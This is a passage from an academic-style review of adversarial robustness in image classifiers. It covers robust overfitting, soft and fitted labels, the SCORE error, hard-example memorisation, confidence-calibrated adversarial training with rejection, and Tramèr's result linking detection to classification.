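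Temperatures above 1 make the teacher less confident. Suppose there are two classes and the teacher's output for "cat" exceeds that for "dog" by 2, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. With $T = 1.47$ that probability falls to 0.80, and with $\lambda = 0.8$ the target is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 = 0.84.

The fitting rule picks the $T$ and $\lambda$ that give the lowest cross-entropy on attacked validation images. The formula also needs a copied label for each of these images, and a deliberately overfitted network supplies a substitute. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 at the best and last checkpoints (saved versions of the network). The fixed soft labels use $T = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, values suggested in earlier work.

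| Dataset | Training labels | Best (%) | Last (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Copied | 47.35 | 41.42 | 5.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Soft, fixed | 48.76 | 46.33 | 2.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Soft, fitted | 49.05 | 48.80 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | Copied | 24.79 | 19.75 | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | Soft, fixed | 25.77 | 23.58 | 2.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Soft, fitted | 26.36 | 26.24 | 0.12 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Copied | 17.20 | 15.40 | 1.80 |
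| Tiny-ImageNet | Soft, fixed | 17.86 | 17.18 | 0.68 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Soft, fitted | 18.29 | 18.39 | −0.10 |

The fitted labels nearly eliminate robust overfitting on all three datasets, which is the best evidence for the label-noise account. They improve peak performance much less. On CIFAR-10, the last checkpoint gains 7.38 points but the best one gains only 1.70, and early stopping would have selected the best one anyway. With TRADES instead of standard adversarial training, the drop from the best checkpoint to the last shrinks from 2.97 to 0.36 points, while the best accuracy rises only from 48.50% to 48.75%.

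These tests all stay within the training threat model, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255, so they do not measure whether softer labels help against unseen attacks.

### SCORE, a robust error based on the true label

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar criticism, starting from the definition of robust error. The usual objective penalises even a model that gives the exact true probabilities for every possible image, because it compares the model's output at $x'$, which is $p(y|x')$, with $p(y|x)$. Such a model is therefore not the optimum of adversarial training. Pang and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the definition and one of the main reasons robust models lose clean accuracy.

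Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the model at $x'$ with the truth at $x'$. Writing $p_\theta$ for the model's probabilities and $D$ for a distance between distributions, the usual error and SCORE are

$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'} D\big(p(y|x),\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'} D\big(p(y|x'),\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

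Nobody can compute $R_{\text{SCORE}}$ for real images, since $p(y|x')$ is unknown, but the triangle inequality limits how far it can be from the usual error. For any $x'$, the distance from the truth at $x'$ to the model is at most the distance from the truth at $x'$ to the truth at $x$, plus the distance from there to the model:

$$D\big(p(y|x'),p_\theta(y|x')\big) \le D\big(p(y|x'),p(y|x)\big) + D\big(p(y|x),p_\theta(y|x')\big)$$

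Taking the worst $x'$ for each term and averaging over images gives $R_{\text{SCORE}} \le R_{\text{usual}} + C$, where

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'} D\big(p(y|x),\,p(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

The same inequality applied to the other two sides of the triangle gives $R_{\text{usual}} \le R_{\text{SCORE}} + C$ and $C \le R_{\text{SCORE}} + R_{\text{usual}}$. Together,

$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C$$

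The constant $C$ measures how much the true label distribution changes within the budget, and it doesn't depend on the model. If $D$ is total variation distance, $C$ is the average worst-case label mismatch, so it is at least as large as the average mismatch that Dong and colleagues bound from below.

Suppose every clean picture is certainly a cat and the worst perturbation makes it 80% cat and 20% dog, so $C = 0.2$. A model that gives the true probabilities has a usual error of 0.2 and a SCORE of 0, while one that answers "certainly a cat" everywhere has a usual error of 0 and a SCORE of 0.2. Once the usual error is below 0.2, SCORE must be at least 0.2 minus the usual error, so reducing the usual error further raises this minimum. The model becomes over-smoothed because its predictions change less between images than the true probabilities do.

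Pang and colleagues showed this on a one-dimensional problem where they knew the true probabilities and $C$ was about 0.12. Both errors fell for roughly the first 100 training steps. When the usual error reached about 0.12, SCORE began to rise while the usual error kept falling.

Adversarial training normally uses KL divergence as its loss, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so these bounds don't apply to it directly. Pinsker's inequality relates KL divergence to $\ell_1$ distance. With $C$ measured in $\ell_1$ distance, SCORE can be zero only if the usual KL loss is at least $C^2/2$. In the cat example the $\ell_1$ distance is 0.4, so this minimum is 0.08.

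This explains how a model can become overconfident, but it explains robust overfitting less well. Rice and colleagues measured whether the model's top class matched the copied label. Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely true class stays the same within the budget, so they see no need for a new test of robustness. A model that assigns full probability to "cat" for every permitted version of a cat image would therefore get a perfect score on the existing test. Over-smoothing alone doesn't explain why the measured error rises on test images while it falls on training images. Pang and colleagues' toy problem also had 60,000 training examples in one dimension, so it shows a bias in the objective but provides little evidence about fitting a small sample too closely. They describe their account of overfitting as a source of insight, not as conclusive.

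In practice, they replaced KL divergence with squared error. For a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.39% to 49.41% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. With TRADES, the gain was mostly in clean accuracy, which rose from 81.47% to 83.50%. For a larger network trained with a million generated images, accuracy rose from 85.97% to 88.61% on clean images and from 60.73% to 61.04% under attack. These results fit the idea that the usual loss over-smooths. But the new loss still uses the original labels, so the gains can't come from correcting them.

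The criticism also applies to TRADES, which trains the model to make the same prediction at $x'$ as at $x$. Pang and colleagues prove that, for any distance $D$ that is a metric, the TRADES error lies between the usual robust error and a fixed multiple of it, so reducing the TRADES error to zero over-smooths the model in the same way.

### What the proofs depend on

The lower bound of Dong and colleagues makes the strong assumption that the probability of the correct class curves upwards, by at least $\sigma_m$, in every direction and at every point within the budget. But the proof also uses a peak where that probability equals 1, and no smooth function curves upwards at a peak. If the peak is within the budget, the assumption is false there. If the peak is outside, the assumption doesn't cover the whole path from $x$ to the peak, and the proof needs it to. Even if we read $\sigma_m$ as the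 size of the curvature regardless of its sign, the probability would still have to bend in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image, including changes to background pixels in a picture of a cat.

The simpler bound, with the slope $g$, avoids this assumption. Wherever the true probability has a nonzero slope, a small enough step in the right direction produces some mismatch. But this bound doesn't relate the mismatch to data quality or show how large it is. The worked example doesn't establish a size either, because its 0.1 is an assumption. The labels of its clean images are certain, so $1-p_y(x)$ is zero and the lemma doesn't guarantee any mismatch for them.

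Real attackers don't know the true distribution, so Dong and colleagues also need to show that a trained network approximates it. Their proof covers the training images with balls of radius $\rho\varepsilon$, where $\rho \ge 1$, and treats the average label within each ball as an estimate of the true probabilities there. The number of balls is the covering number, $N_{\rho\varepsilon}$. With $K$ classes, the guaranteed error includes the term

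$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa N_{\rho\varepsilon}K}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where $\kappa$ controls how many training images the guarantee covers. With ten classes, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 2$, which covers at least half of the images, getting this term down to 0.1 takes an average of about 3,700 images per ball. All 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would have to fit into 13 balls. If each image needs its own ball instead, the term is about 6, and a bound of 6 on a distance that never exceeds 1 guarantees nothing.

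Small balls seem unlikely to hold that many images, because high-dimensional images tend to be far apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that in four image datasets, apart from a handful of noisy examples, images of different classes were more than $2\varepsilon$ apart in $\ell_\infty$ at the usual budgets. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ can't contain two images that far apart, so all the images in it have the same label, and averaging their labels puts all the probability on one class. Larger balls would mix the classes, but another error term in the guarantee grows in proportion to the radius.

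The same measurement also gives a reason to doubt that permitted perturbations change the correct labels much, because a perturbed image stays closer to its original than to any training image of another class. But pixel distance is a poor guide to what an image shows, and only people's judgements of the perturbed images could settle whether the correct labels change.

The remedy has a similar problem, because it uses a network's own probabilities in place of the true ones. Minimizing cross-entropy recovers the true distribution only if the validation labels are drawn from it. Dong and colleagues make their validation set by attacking clean images and describe no relabelling, so its labels are presumably also copied from the clean images. The fitting rule would then select the teacher that best predicts copied labels on unseen images. This may well be a good way to prevent overconfidence,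 but it doesn't show that the new labels are closer to $p(y|x')$.

Dong and colleagues ran one check with labels that were arguably known. They blended each CIFAR-10 image with one from another class, took the proportions of the blend as the true label distribution, and kept only the first image's label. The best temperatures for individual images mostly fell between 0.5 and 1.5, which supports using a single value for the whole dataset. However, blending two photographs is very different from adding an adversarial perturbation. They acknowledge that their calibration improves the labels only on average, and that learning the true distribution for individual images remains an open problem.

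### Hard examples and the random-label test

The main rival explanation is that robust overfitting comes from memorising a minority of hard images. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, identified such images with 60 adversarially trained models, covering six training methods and ten random seeds. They took each model at its peak, before overfitting set in. For ResNet-18, all 60 models misclassified attacked versions of the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which they call robustly unlearnable.

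They then shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images, left all other labels unchanged and trained a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training. It still reached almost 100% accuracy under attack on the shuffled images, so it must have memorised them. Its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with the original labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images severely reduced test accuracy.

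This is a problem for the label-noise account. If slightly wrong labels on these images caused the overfitting, making most of the labels completely wrong should have made the overfitting much worse. A defender could reply that the network was already fitting the original labels as noise, so shuffling them added nothing. Lee and Chung conclude that fitting these images is practically the same as fitting random noise. But that describes what a particular network can learn. A small MobileNet-V2 had 8,979 unlearnable images and the much larger WRN-34-10 had only 1,559, whereas an image's true label distribution is the same for both networks.

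Another possible reply is that the test leaves the labels of the other 45,000 or so images unchanged, and a mild mismatch in those labels could still do harm. The test can't exclude this. In a separate experiment, though, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable ones, and overfitting grew as that share rose. They also prove that overfitting can occur in a simple two-layer network whose labels are all correct. This network can't represent the feature that identifies some of the images, so it memorises the noise in them, and an attacker can exploit what it memorised.

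The hard-example account also has a gap. In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, robust accuracy dropped by 5.93 points for ResNet-18 and by 6.25 for the larger WRN-34-10, though one might expect larger networks to overfit less because they have fewer unlearnable images. Larger networks may be better at memorising the hard images that remain, which would offset having fewer of them.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result with a different definition of hardness, based on how often a model misclassifies an image during training. Randomising the labels of the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images left the robust accuracy curve close to that of normal training. The network's accuracy on these images under attack reached up to 100% when they were included in training and was 0% when they were left out. The timing is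 also consistent with this result, since robust test accuracy began to fall just as the network started to fit the hard images, right after the learning rate was cut.

Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. The hard images are therefore useful for ordinary classification, so their original labels are unlikely to be mostly mistakes. Lee and colleagues tested this more directly by training networks on only 10,000 images. Ordinary training on the hardest images gave 77.60% clean accuracy, almost as much as the 78.46% from the easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest images gave 8.68% robust accuracy, which is worse than guessing, compared with 39.56% from the easiest.

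Under both accounts, hard images should get softer labels, so the success of soft labels doesn't show which account is right. In Dong and colleagues' theorem, the guaranteed noise is largest where the true class is least certain. Lee and colleagues found that softening the labels of hard images raised robust accuracy, while softening those of easy images lowered it. They therefore propose difficulty-proportional label smoothing.

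Lee and Chung's distillation results suggest that a soft label can help without being accurate. They trained students on the probabilities of two robust teachers, using five distillation methods. One teacher was very confident on the unlearnable images, with an average entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) of 0.059. Its students lost an average of 7.23 points of robust accuracy between their peak and the end of training. The other teacher had an entropy of 1.882, roughly that of an even split over six or seven classes, and its students lost only 0.53 points. The confident teacher was the more robust of the two, with 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 57.71%. It seems doubtful that the true label of a typical hard photograph is spread over six or seven classes. The uncertain teacher more likely helps by reducing the pressure on students to memorise.

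### Adding wrong labels, and removing them all

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NoiLIn*, found that adding wrong labels reduced robust overfitting, the opposite of what we would expect if wrong labels caused it. They attacked each CIFAR-10 image using its correct label, then randomly changed the labels of up to 30% of the images before the network learned from them. The more labels they changed, the higher the robust accuracy at the end of training.

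This is weaker evidence against Dong and colleagues' view than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues drew new random labels throughout training. If a label is wrong 10% of the time, the network sees the correct class in 90% of epochs and various other classes in the rest. These labels average out to the soft label from the ten-class example, and the network has no fixed error to memorise. Lee and Chung shuffled their labels only once, and overfitting continued as before. Overfitting seems to depend on whether a network can fit one confident label per image, whether or not that label is correct.

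*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies linear regression with more input dimensions than training examples. Every training label is correct, and the permitted perturbations can't change the true answer. A model that fit the training data perfectly still had a higher error under attack than one trained with a penalty on large weights.

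The reason is that part of the model's error points in directions that have no effect on the true answer, and an attacker can push the input in exactly those directions. Let $a$ be the squared error along the true direction and $b$ the squared error across it. Ordinary error is $a + b$, and error under attack is

$$a + (1+\varepsilon^2)\,b + \sqrt{\tfrac{8\varepsilon^2}{\pi}\,b\,(a+b)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, a model with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$ has an error of 0.67 under attack. If the penalty changes these values to $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.2$, ordinary error stays at 0.4 but the error under attack falls to 0.61. Perfect fitting can therefore harm robustness even when every label is correct.

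However, the regression models had no adversarial training, so no label was copied to a perturbed input. Donhauser and colleagues note that in this setting, training on perturbations that truly preserve the answer would recover the correct rule exactly. Their adversarially trained classifiers also overfitted without noise in the clean labels, but the perturbations in those experiments could change the true answer. The regression proof therefore shows that label errors aren't necessary for this kind of overfitting, but it doesn't show whether they add to it in adversarial training.

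Perfect fitting isn't always harmful either. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that some networks fit an attacked training set almost perfectly and still do well on new attacked inputs, given suitable data quality, class separation and perturbation size. Training may not find those networks. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) similarly cautions that earlier theory showed particular perfectly fitting models to be fragile but didn't rule out better ones. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists other explanations, which concern the amount of data that robust learning needs, the limits of what networks can express, and the stability of training. Several of these causes could operate together.

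### Why this evidence doesn't reach unseen attacks

All these explanations concern a model that meets the same kind of attack on new images. Dong and colleagues' theorem does suggest one reason why training on large perturbations might do wider harm, since the guaranteed label noise grows with the radius, at least at first. That could help explain why the networks Kang and colleagues trained with a large $\ell_\infty$ budget did worse against $\ell_2$ attacks than those trained with a moderate one. But the large-budget networks also did better against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and wrong labels alone don't explain why performance would improve on one attack and get worse on another.

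## The view that confident labels do not extrapolate

Dong and colleagues explain poor performance on new images under a familiar attack, whereas Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection*, link the training label to poor performance under unseen attacks. Standard adversarial training pushes the model towards full confidence in the original class throughout the norm ball used in training. Stutz and colleagues argue that the model can't sensibly extend this behaviour outside the ball. It can't predict "cat" with full confidence in every direction, because some directions lead to pictures of dogs. It has to switch from one confident answer to another somewhere, and the training doesn't determine where. An attacker with a larger budget or a different norm can look for confident mistakes outside the ball.

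Low confidence extrapolates more easily than a confident label. If a model has learned to lower its confidence as an image moves away from a clean one, its confidence can stay low even further away than the training examples, and it can then reject the input. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) is meant to produce this behavior.

### How CCAT works

CCAT trains on clean images with their ordinary labels and on attacked images with softened labels. Its attack raises the highest probability the model gives to any wrong class, whereas standard PGD raises the loss on the correct class.

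The two goals can lead to different perturbations. Suppose one perturbation makes a ten-class model spread its probability evenly, while another makes it give 0.8 to a wrong class and 0.2 to the right one. The loss is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$ for the even spread and $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$ for the confident mistake, so standard PGD selects the even spread. But a model that rejects uncertain inputs would reject that image and accept the confident mistake, so CCAT trains against the latter.

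The label of the attacked image then depends on the size of the perturbation. CCAT mixes the original one-hot label $y$, which puts all the probability on one class, with an even split over the $K$ classes:

$$\tilde y = \lambda\,y + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

The exponent $\rho$ sets how quickly the confidence falls. With $\rho = 10$ and ten classes, a perturbation at a tenth of the budget has $\lambda = 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The true class gets 0.35 + 0.65/10 ≈ 0.41, and each of the other nine gets 0.065. At a fifth of the budget the true class gets 0.20, and by half the budget the target is practically uniform.

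CCAT's labels aren't estimates of $p(y|x')$. If the budget is 8/255, a tenth of it is 0.8/255, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. CCAT's label gives a cat a probability of only 41% after such a change, but a person would be no less sure of the cat than before. If the picture is still certainly a cat, the copied label has no mismatch, while CCAT's label is 0.59 from the truth in total variation. CCAT therefore adds label mismatch on purpose, which is meant to improve the model's behaviour outside the ball.

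At test time, the model rejects any input whose highest predicted probability is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold on held-out clean images so that the model accepts 99% of those it classifies correctly.

### An example with two inputs

Stutz and colleagues also prove that confident labels can do harm in a problem with only two possible inputs, exactly $\varepsilon$ apart. The left input makes up $p_0 = 0.3$ of the data and always belongs to class A. The right input makes up the other 0.7 and always belongs to class B. An ordinary classifier can classify both inputs correctly, but an attacker can move either input onto the other.

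Under standard adversarial training, the attacker moves each input to whichever of the two points has the lower predicted probability for the correct class. Any difference between the model's probabilities at the two points therefore raises the loss. The loss is lowest when the model assigns 0.3 to A and 0.7 to B at both points, so it predicts B everywhere and gets 30% of the clean data wrong.

CCAT softens the label of an input that the attacker has moved. At the left point, the model sees clean A inputs with weight 0.3 and moved B inputs with weight 0.7. The moved inputs have a target of $(1+\lambda)/2$ for B and $(1-\lambda)/2$ for A. Class A comes out ahead if

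$$0.3 + 0.7\cdot\frac{1-\lambda}{2} \;>\; 0.7\cdot\frac{1+\lambda}{2}$$

which simplifies to $\lambda < 3/7$. At the right point, B is ahead for any $\lambda$. The error can therefore reach zero if the weight at distance $\varepsilon$ is below 3/7, and the formula above makes it exactly zero there.

This proposition concerns mistakes on clean data and involves no unseen attack. It also applies only when a clean input of one class lies within the perturbation budget of a clean input of another, which is rare in the datasets that *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured. It shows how confident labels can reduce clean accuracy, but it gives little support to the claim about extrapolation, which depends on experiments.

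### Results on unseen attacks

In the main experiments, Stutz and colleagues trained networks against $\ell_\infty$ attacks only. They tested each image against seven attacks and took the worst result. An attack counted as successful only if the model accepted the altered image and misclassified it. The table shows the error on SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits.

| Test attack on SVHN | Standard adversarial training (% error) | CCAT (% error) |
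|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, training budget | 56.0 | 39.1 |
| $\ell_\infty$, larger budget | 88.4 | 53.1 |
| $\ell_2$ | 99.4 | 29.0 |
| $\ell_1$ | 99.5 | 31.7 |

Standard training fails on nearly every image under the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, while CCAT does better against them than against the attack it trained on. This fits the theory, because concentrated $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ changes put the image far outside the $\ell_\infty$ ball, and CCAT trains the model to assign equal probability to every label by the edge of that ball. The $\ell_2$ budget was probably large, since Kang and colleagues found that $\ell_\infty$ training usually gives real protection against moderate $\ell_2$ attacks.

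*Robust Models Are Less Overconfident* supports part of the diagnosis. It reports that the confidence of adversarially trained models helps identify their wrong predictions, but that these models do about as badly as non-robust models against unseen adversaries.

CCAT did much worse on CIFAR-10, with an error of 68.4% on the training attack and 92.4% at double the budget. Standard adversarial training had a lower error on the training attack, 61.3%, even without rejecting any images.

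### Rejecting an image is not classifying it

When Stutz and colleagues turned rejection off, CCAT's error under attack was 91.0% on SVHN and 95.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.9% and 61.3% for standard training. Without rejection, then, CCAT does worse than random guessing under attack, and its good results on SVHN come from rejecting inputs.

Stutz and colleagues reply that the comparison is fair because the standard models could reject inputs too. The threshold also depends only on clean images, so CCAT can't win by rejecting most inputs or by tuning the threshold to the test attacks. This is a good answer to the charge of unequal treatment, but it doesn't settle whether a rejection is good enough, which depends on what the system does next. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly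 altered "speed limit 60" sign. If the car then needs a human to step in, an attacker who only wanted to disrupt it has succeeded.

One response is to penalize rejections. *ATRO* (2020) does this in adversarial training by counting each rejection as between 0 and ½ of an error. With two classes, a random guess is wrong half of the time, so a higher penalty would make rejection pointless. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2024) studies the theory of training losses for robust classifiers that can reject inputs.

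Chen and colleagues reduce the penalty for rejecting an image as the perturbation grows, since it is reasonable to reject a badly distorted image but not one that is almost clean. CCAT does very badly by this standard. On MNIST, an attacker could get 99.3% of the test images rejected with a perturbation of at most 0.02. That is a fifteenth of the training budget of 0.3, and with $\rho = 10$ the training target for the true class at that size is only about 0.55, so these rejections are what the training is designed to produce. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, for every one of the 1,000 test images, the model either accepted and misclassified some perturbation within the training budget or rejected a perturbation of 0.4/255 or less.

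### What stronger attacks found

The original evaluation of CCAT relied heavily on a version of PGD with backtracking, which adjusts its step size during the attack. Chen and colleagues designed a stronger attack that targets each wrong class separately, tries several step sizes, and keeps the altered image that the model most confidently assigns to a wrong class. They measured the share of images for which the model accepts and correctly classifies the clean version and rejects every perturbed version it misclassifies. The last column shows results for standard adversarial training with confidence-based rejection, under the stronger attack combined with AutoAttack.

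| Dataset and $\ell_\infty$ budget | CCAT, original attack (%) | CCAT, stronger attack (%) | Standard training with rejection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (training budget) | 88.5 | 83.2 | 91.6 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3 | 75.5 | 0.0 |
| SVHN, 8/255 (training budget) | 64.1 | 45.3 | 46.1 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3 | 9.1 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (training budget) | 43.7 | 27.7 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2 | 8.8 | 10.5 |

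On SVHN, CCAT's advantage at the larger budget disappears. Adding AutoAttack lowers its score further, from 9.1% to 5.5%. These scores are low even though Chen and colleagues set the thresholds on SVHN and CIFAR-10 to reject 5% of correctly classified clean images instead of 1%, which should have helped CCAT. The CIFAR-10 result at double the budget is less surprising, because the original error was already 92.4%, leaving only 7.6%.

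MNIST is the exception, where CCAT keeps 75.5% at a budget of 0.4 while standard training with rejection drops to zero. CCAT also does better on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it rejected 9.12% of them and classified 93.18% of the rest correctly, while standard training with the same kind of threshold rejected 13.00% and classified 90.55% of the rest correctly. The clean-image result agrees with the two-input example, which was also about clean accuracy.

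Chen and colleagues tested only $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ results on SVHN, the most direct evidence about new types of attack, haven't had the same scrutiny. They may hold up better, since a concentrated change takes the image further outside the training ball. But the SVHN score at 16/255 fell from 62.3% to 9.1% under a better search, so the original $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ figures are weak evidence until someone repeats the test for those norms.

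Other descriptions of CCAT don't reflect this. Stutz's thesis, *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2022), predates the new attack and repeats that the method successfully rejects adversarial inputs. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023), published a few months after the re-evaluation, still says CCAT reliably rejects perturbed inputs.

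### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

CCAT is one of many attempts to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them. Many of these failed once attackers adapted to them. Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Tramèr (2021) gives a general reason to expect such failures in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proves that anyone can turn a robust detector into a classifier that is equally robust at half the perturbation size.

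Suppose a detector withstands perturbations of up to 8/255 on some image, meaning that it classifies the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies everything within 8/255 of it. An attacker then changes the image by 4/255. If the detector labels the altered image, the label is correct. If it rejects the image, we search everything within 4/255 of the altered image for an input that the detector accepts, and use that input's label. The search must succeed because the clean image is within range and the detector accepts it. Any input we find is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the clean image, so its label is correct.

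Conversely, we can turn a classifier that is robust at 4/255 into a detector for 8/255 by rejecting any input whose predicted class changes somewhere within 4/255. Rejection therefore helps, but by at most a factor of two in perturbation size.

This proof turns a good detector into a classifier that needs no extra training data, but the search it uses is far too slow to run on a neural network. Tramèr argues that data limits today's robust classifiers more than computing power does, since adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. If so, we should be as sceptical of a reported 90% for a detector at 8/255 as of a reported 90% for a classifier at 4/255. When he wrote, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had about 79% at 4/255. He admits that nobody has ruled out getting more robustness from the same data with extra computation.

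Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% against $\ell_2$ attacks of size 2.9, which implies 75% for a classifier at 1.45, where the best known result was 30%. Most of the inventors had tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, match the theorem closely. The best certified classifier had 39% at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

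CCAT wasn't among the 14, but we can apply the same test to Chen and colleagues' figures for the original attack. On SVHN, a robust accuracy of 62.3% at 16/255 implies a classifier with 62.3% at 8/255. The best classifier without rejection in their comparison had 52.0%, which made the claim a little suspicious. On CIFAR-10, 38.2% at 16/255 implies 38.2% at 8/255, where standard adversarial training already had 47.6%. That claim passes the test, but the stronger attack cut the 38.2% at 16/255 to 8.8%, so passing the test doesn't show that a claim is correct.

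The theorem also covers unseen attacks, because it applies to any distance that obeys the triangle inequality and doesn't depend on how the detector was trained. If a CCAT network, which never trained on $\ell_2$ attacks, withstands them on about 71% of SVHN images, the theorem implies a very slow classifier that is equally robust at half the $\ell_2$ budget. The theorem doesn't apply to stickers or patches, because their size is usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels they cover, and that measure breaks the triangle inequality.

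### Other ways of deciding what to reject

CCAT's problem may be partly that it uses confidence to decide which inputs to reject. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, point out that CCAT calibrates the probability of the true class during training but relies on the highest probability at test time, which belongs to a different class when the image is misclassified.

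They show how much this could matter with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that classified 53.58% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Rejecting the least confident images raised accuracy on the rest to 57.23%. Rejecting those with the lowest probability for the true class raised it to 88.75%, with the same limit on how many correct answers could be rejected. That rule requires knowing the right answer, so they train an extra part of the network to predict the true-class probability. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this method did about as well as rejection by confidence, with 48.8% against 50.0% at 8/255 and 11.3% against 10.5% at 16/255. The network seems to be poor at predicting when it is wrong.

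Chen and colleagues' own method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), does not use confidence. It runs a short PGD attack on each input at test time and rejects the input if the predicted class changes. This is a fast approximation to Tramèr's construction of a detector from a classifier, with a smaller search radius. Suppose the budget is 8 and every clean image is on the correct side of the boundary between two classes, at least 6 away from it. The model rejects anything less than 2 from the boundary. A perturbation of up to 4 leaves the image at least 2 away, so the model still classifies it correctly. A perturbation just under 8 may cross the boundary, but by less than 2, so the model rejects the image. CPR therefore classifies inputs with small perturbations and rejects inputs only when the perturbation is larger. Each prediction requires ten or more extra forward and backward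 passes through the network.

CPR's results count against the view that confident labels prevent robustness from extending beyond the training ball. One version of CPR uses a network with standard adversarial training, which learned from copied labels at full confidence. On MNIST at 0.4, it withstood attacks on 90.4% of images, compared with 75.5% for CCAT. The same kind of network had scored zero when it rejected inputs by confidence. The network's predictions outside the training ball were therefore still useful for detecting attacks, even though its confidence wasn't.

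On harder images, no choice of label or rejection rule has worked very well. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, CPR scored 17.1% with a standard adversarially trained network and 21.9% with TRADES, the best result in the comparison. The problem was still open in November 2026, when *Learning to Verify* (2026) listed recognising attacks not seen in training as a requirement for detectors and recommended combining several signals rather than relying on a single confidence score.

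## The view that models rely on features people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to patterns that networks learn from ordinary photographs. These patterns predict the class, but people don't notice them. Ordinary training rewards a network for using them because they improve accuracy. If a tiny change can reverse such a pattern, an attacker can give the network evidence for "dog" in a picture that still looks like a cat to people.

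### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In this account, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, for example a measure of how furry the image looks. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho > 0$$

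It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. It helps the model classify clean images, but an attacker can alter it to cause a wrong prediction.

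### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to classify photographs from non-robust features alone. They first trained an ordinary network. For each training image, they picked a target class, used PGD to perturb the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and labelled the perturbed image with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", and nearly every label in the new training set would look wrong to a person. They then trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on clean photographs with correct labels.

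The target classes were chosen in two ways. In the random version, a picture's visible content carries no information about its label. In the fixed version, every picture in a class is given the label of the same other class, such as the next one on the list. The visible content then predicts the training label perfectly, but the rule is wrong for clean pictures. If dogs are always labeled as frogs, a network that learned from visible shapes would call every clean dog a frog.

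| Training set | CIFAR-10 (% correct on clean test images) | Restricted ImageNet (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

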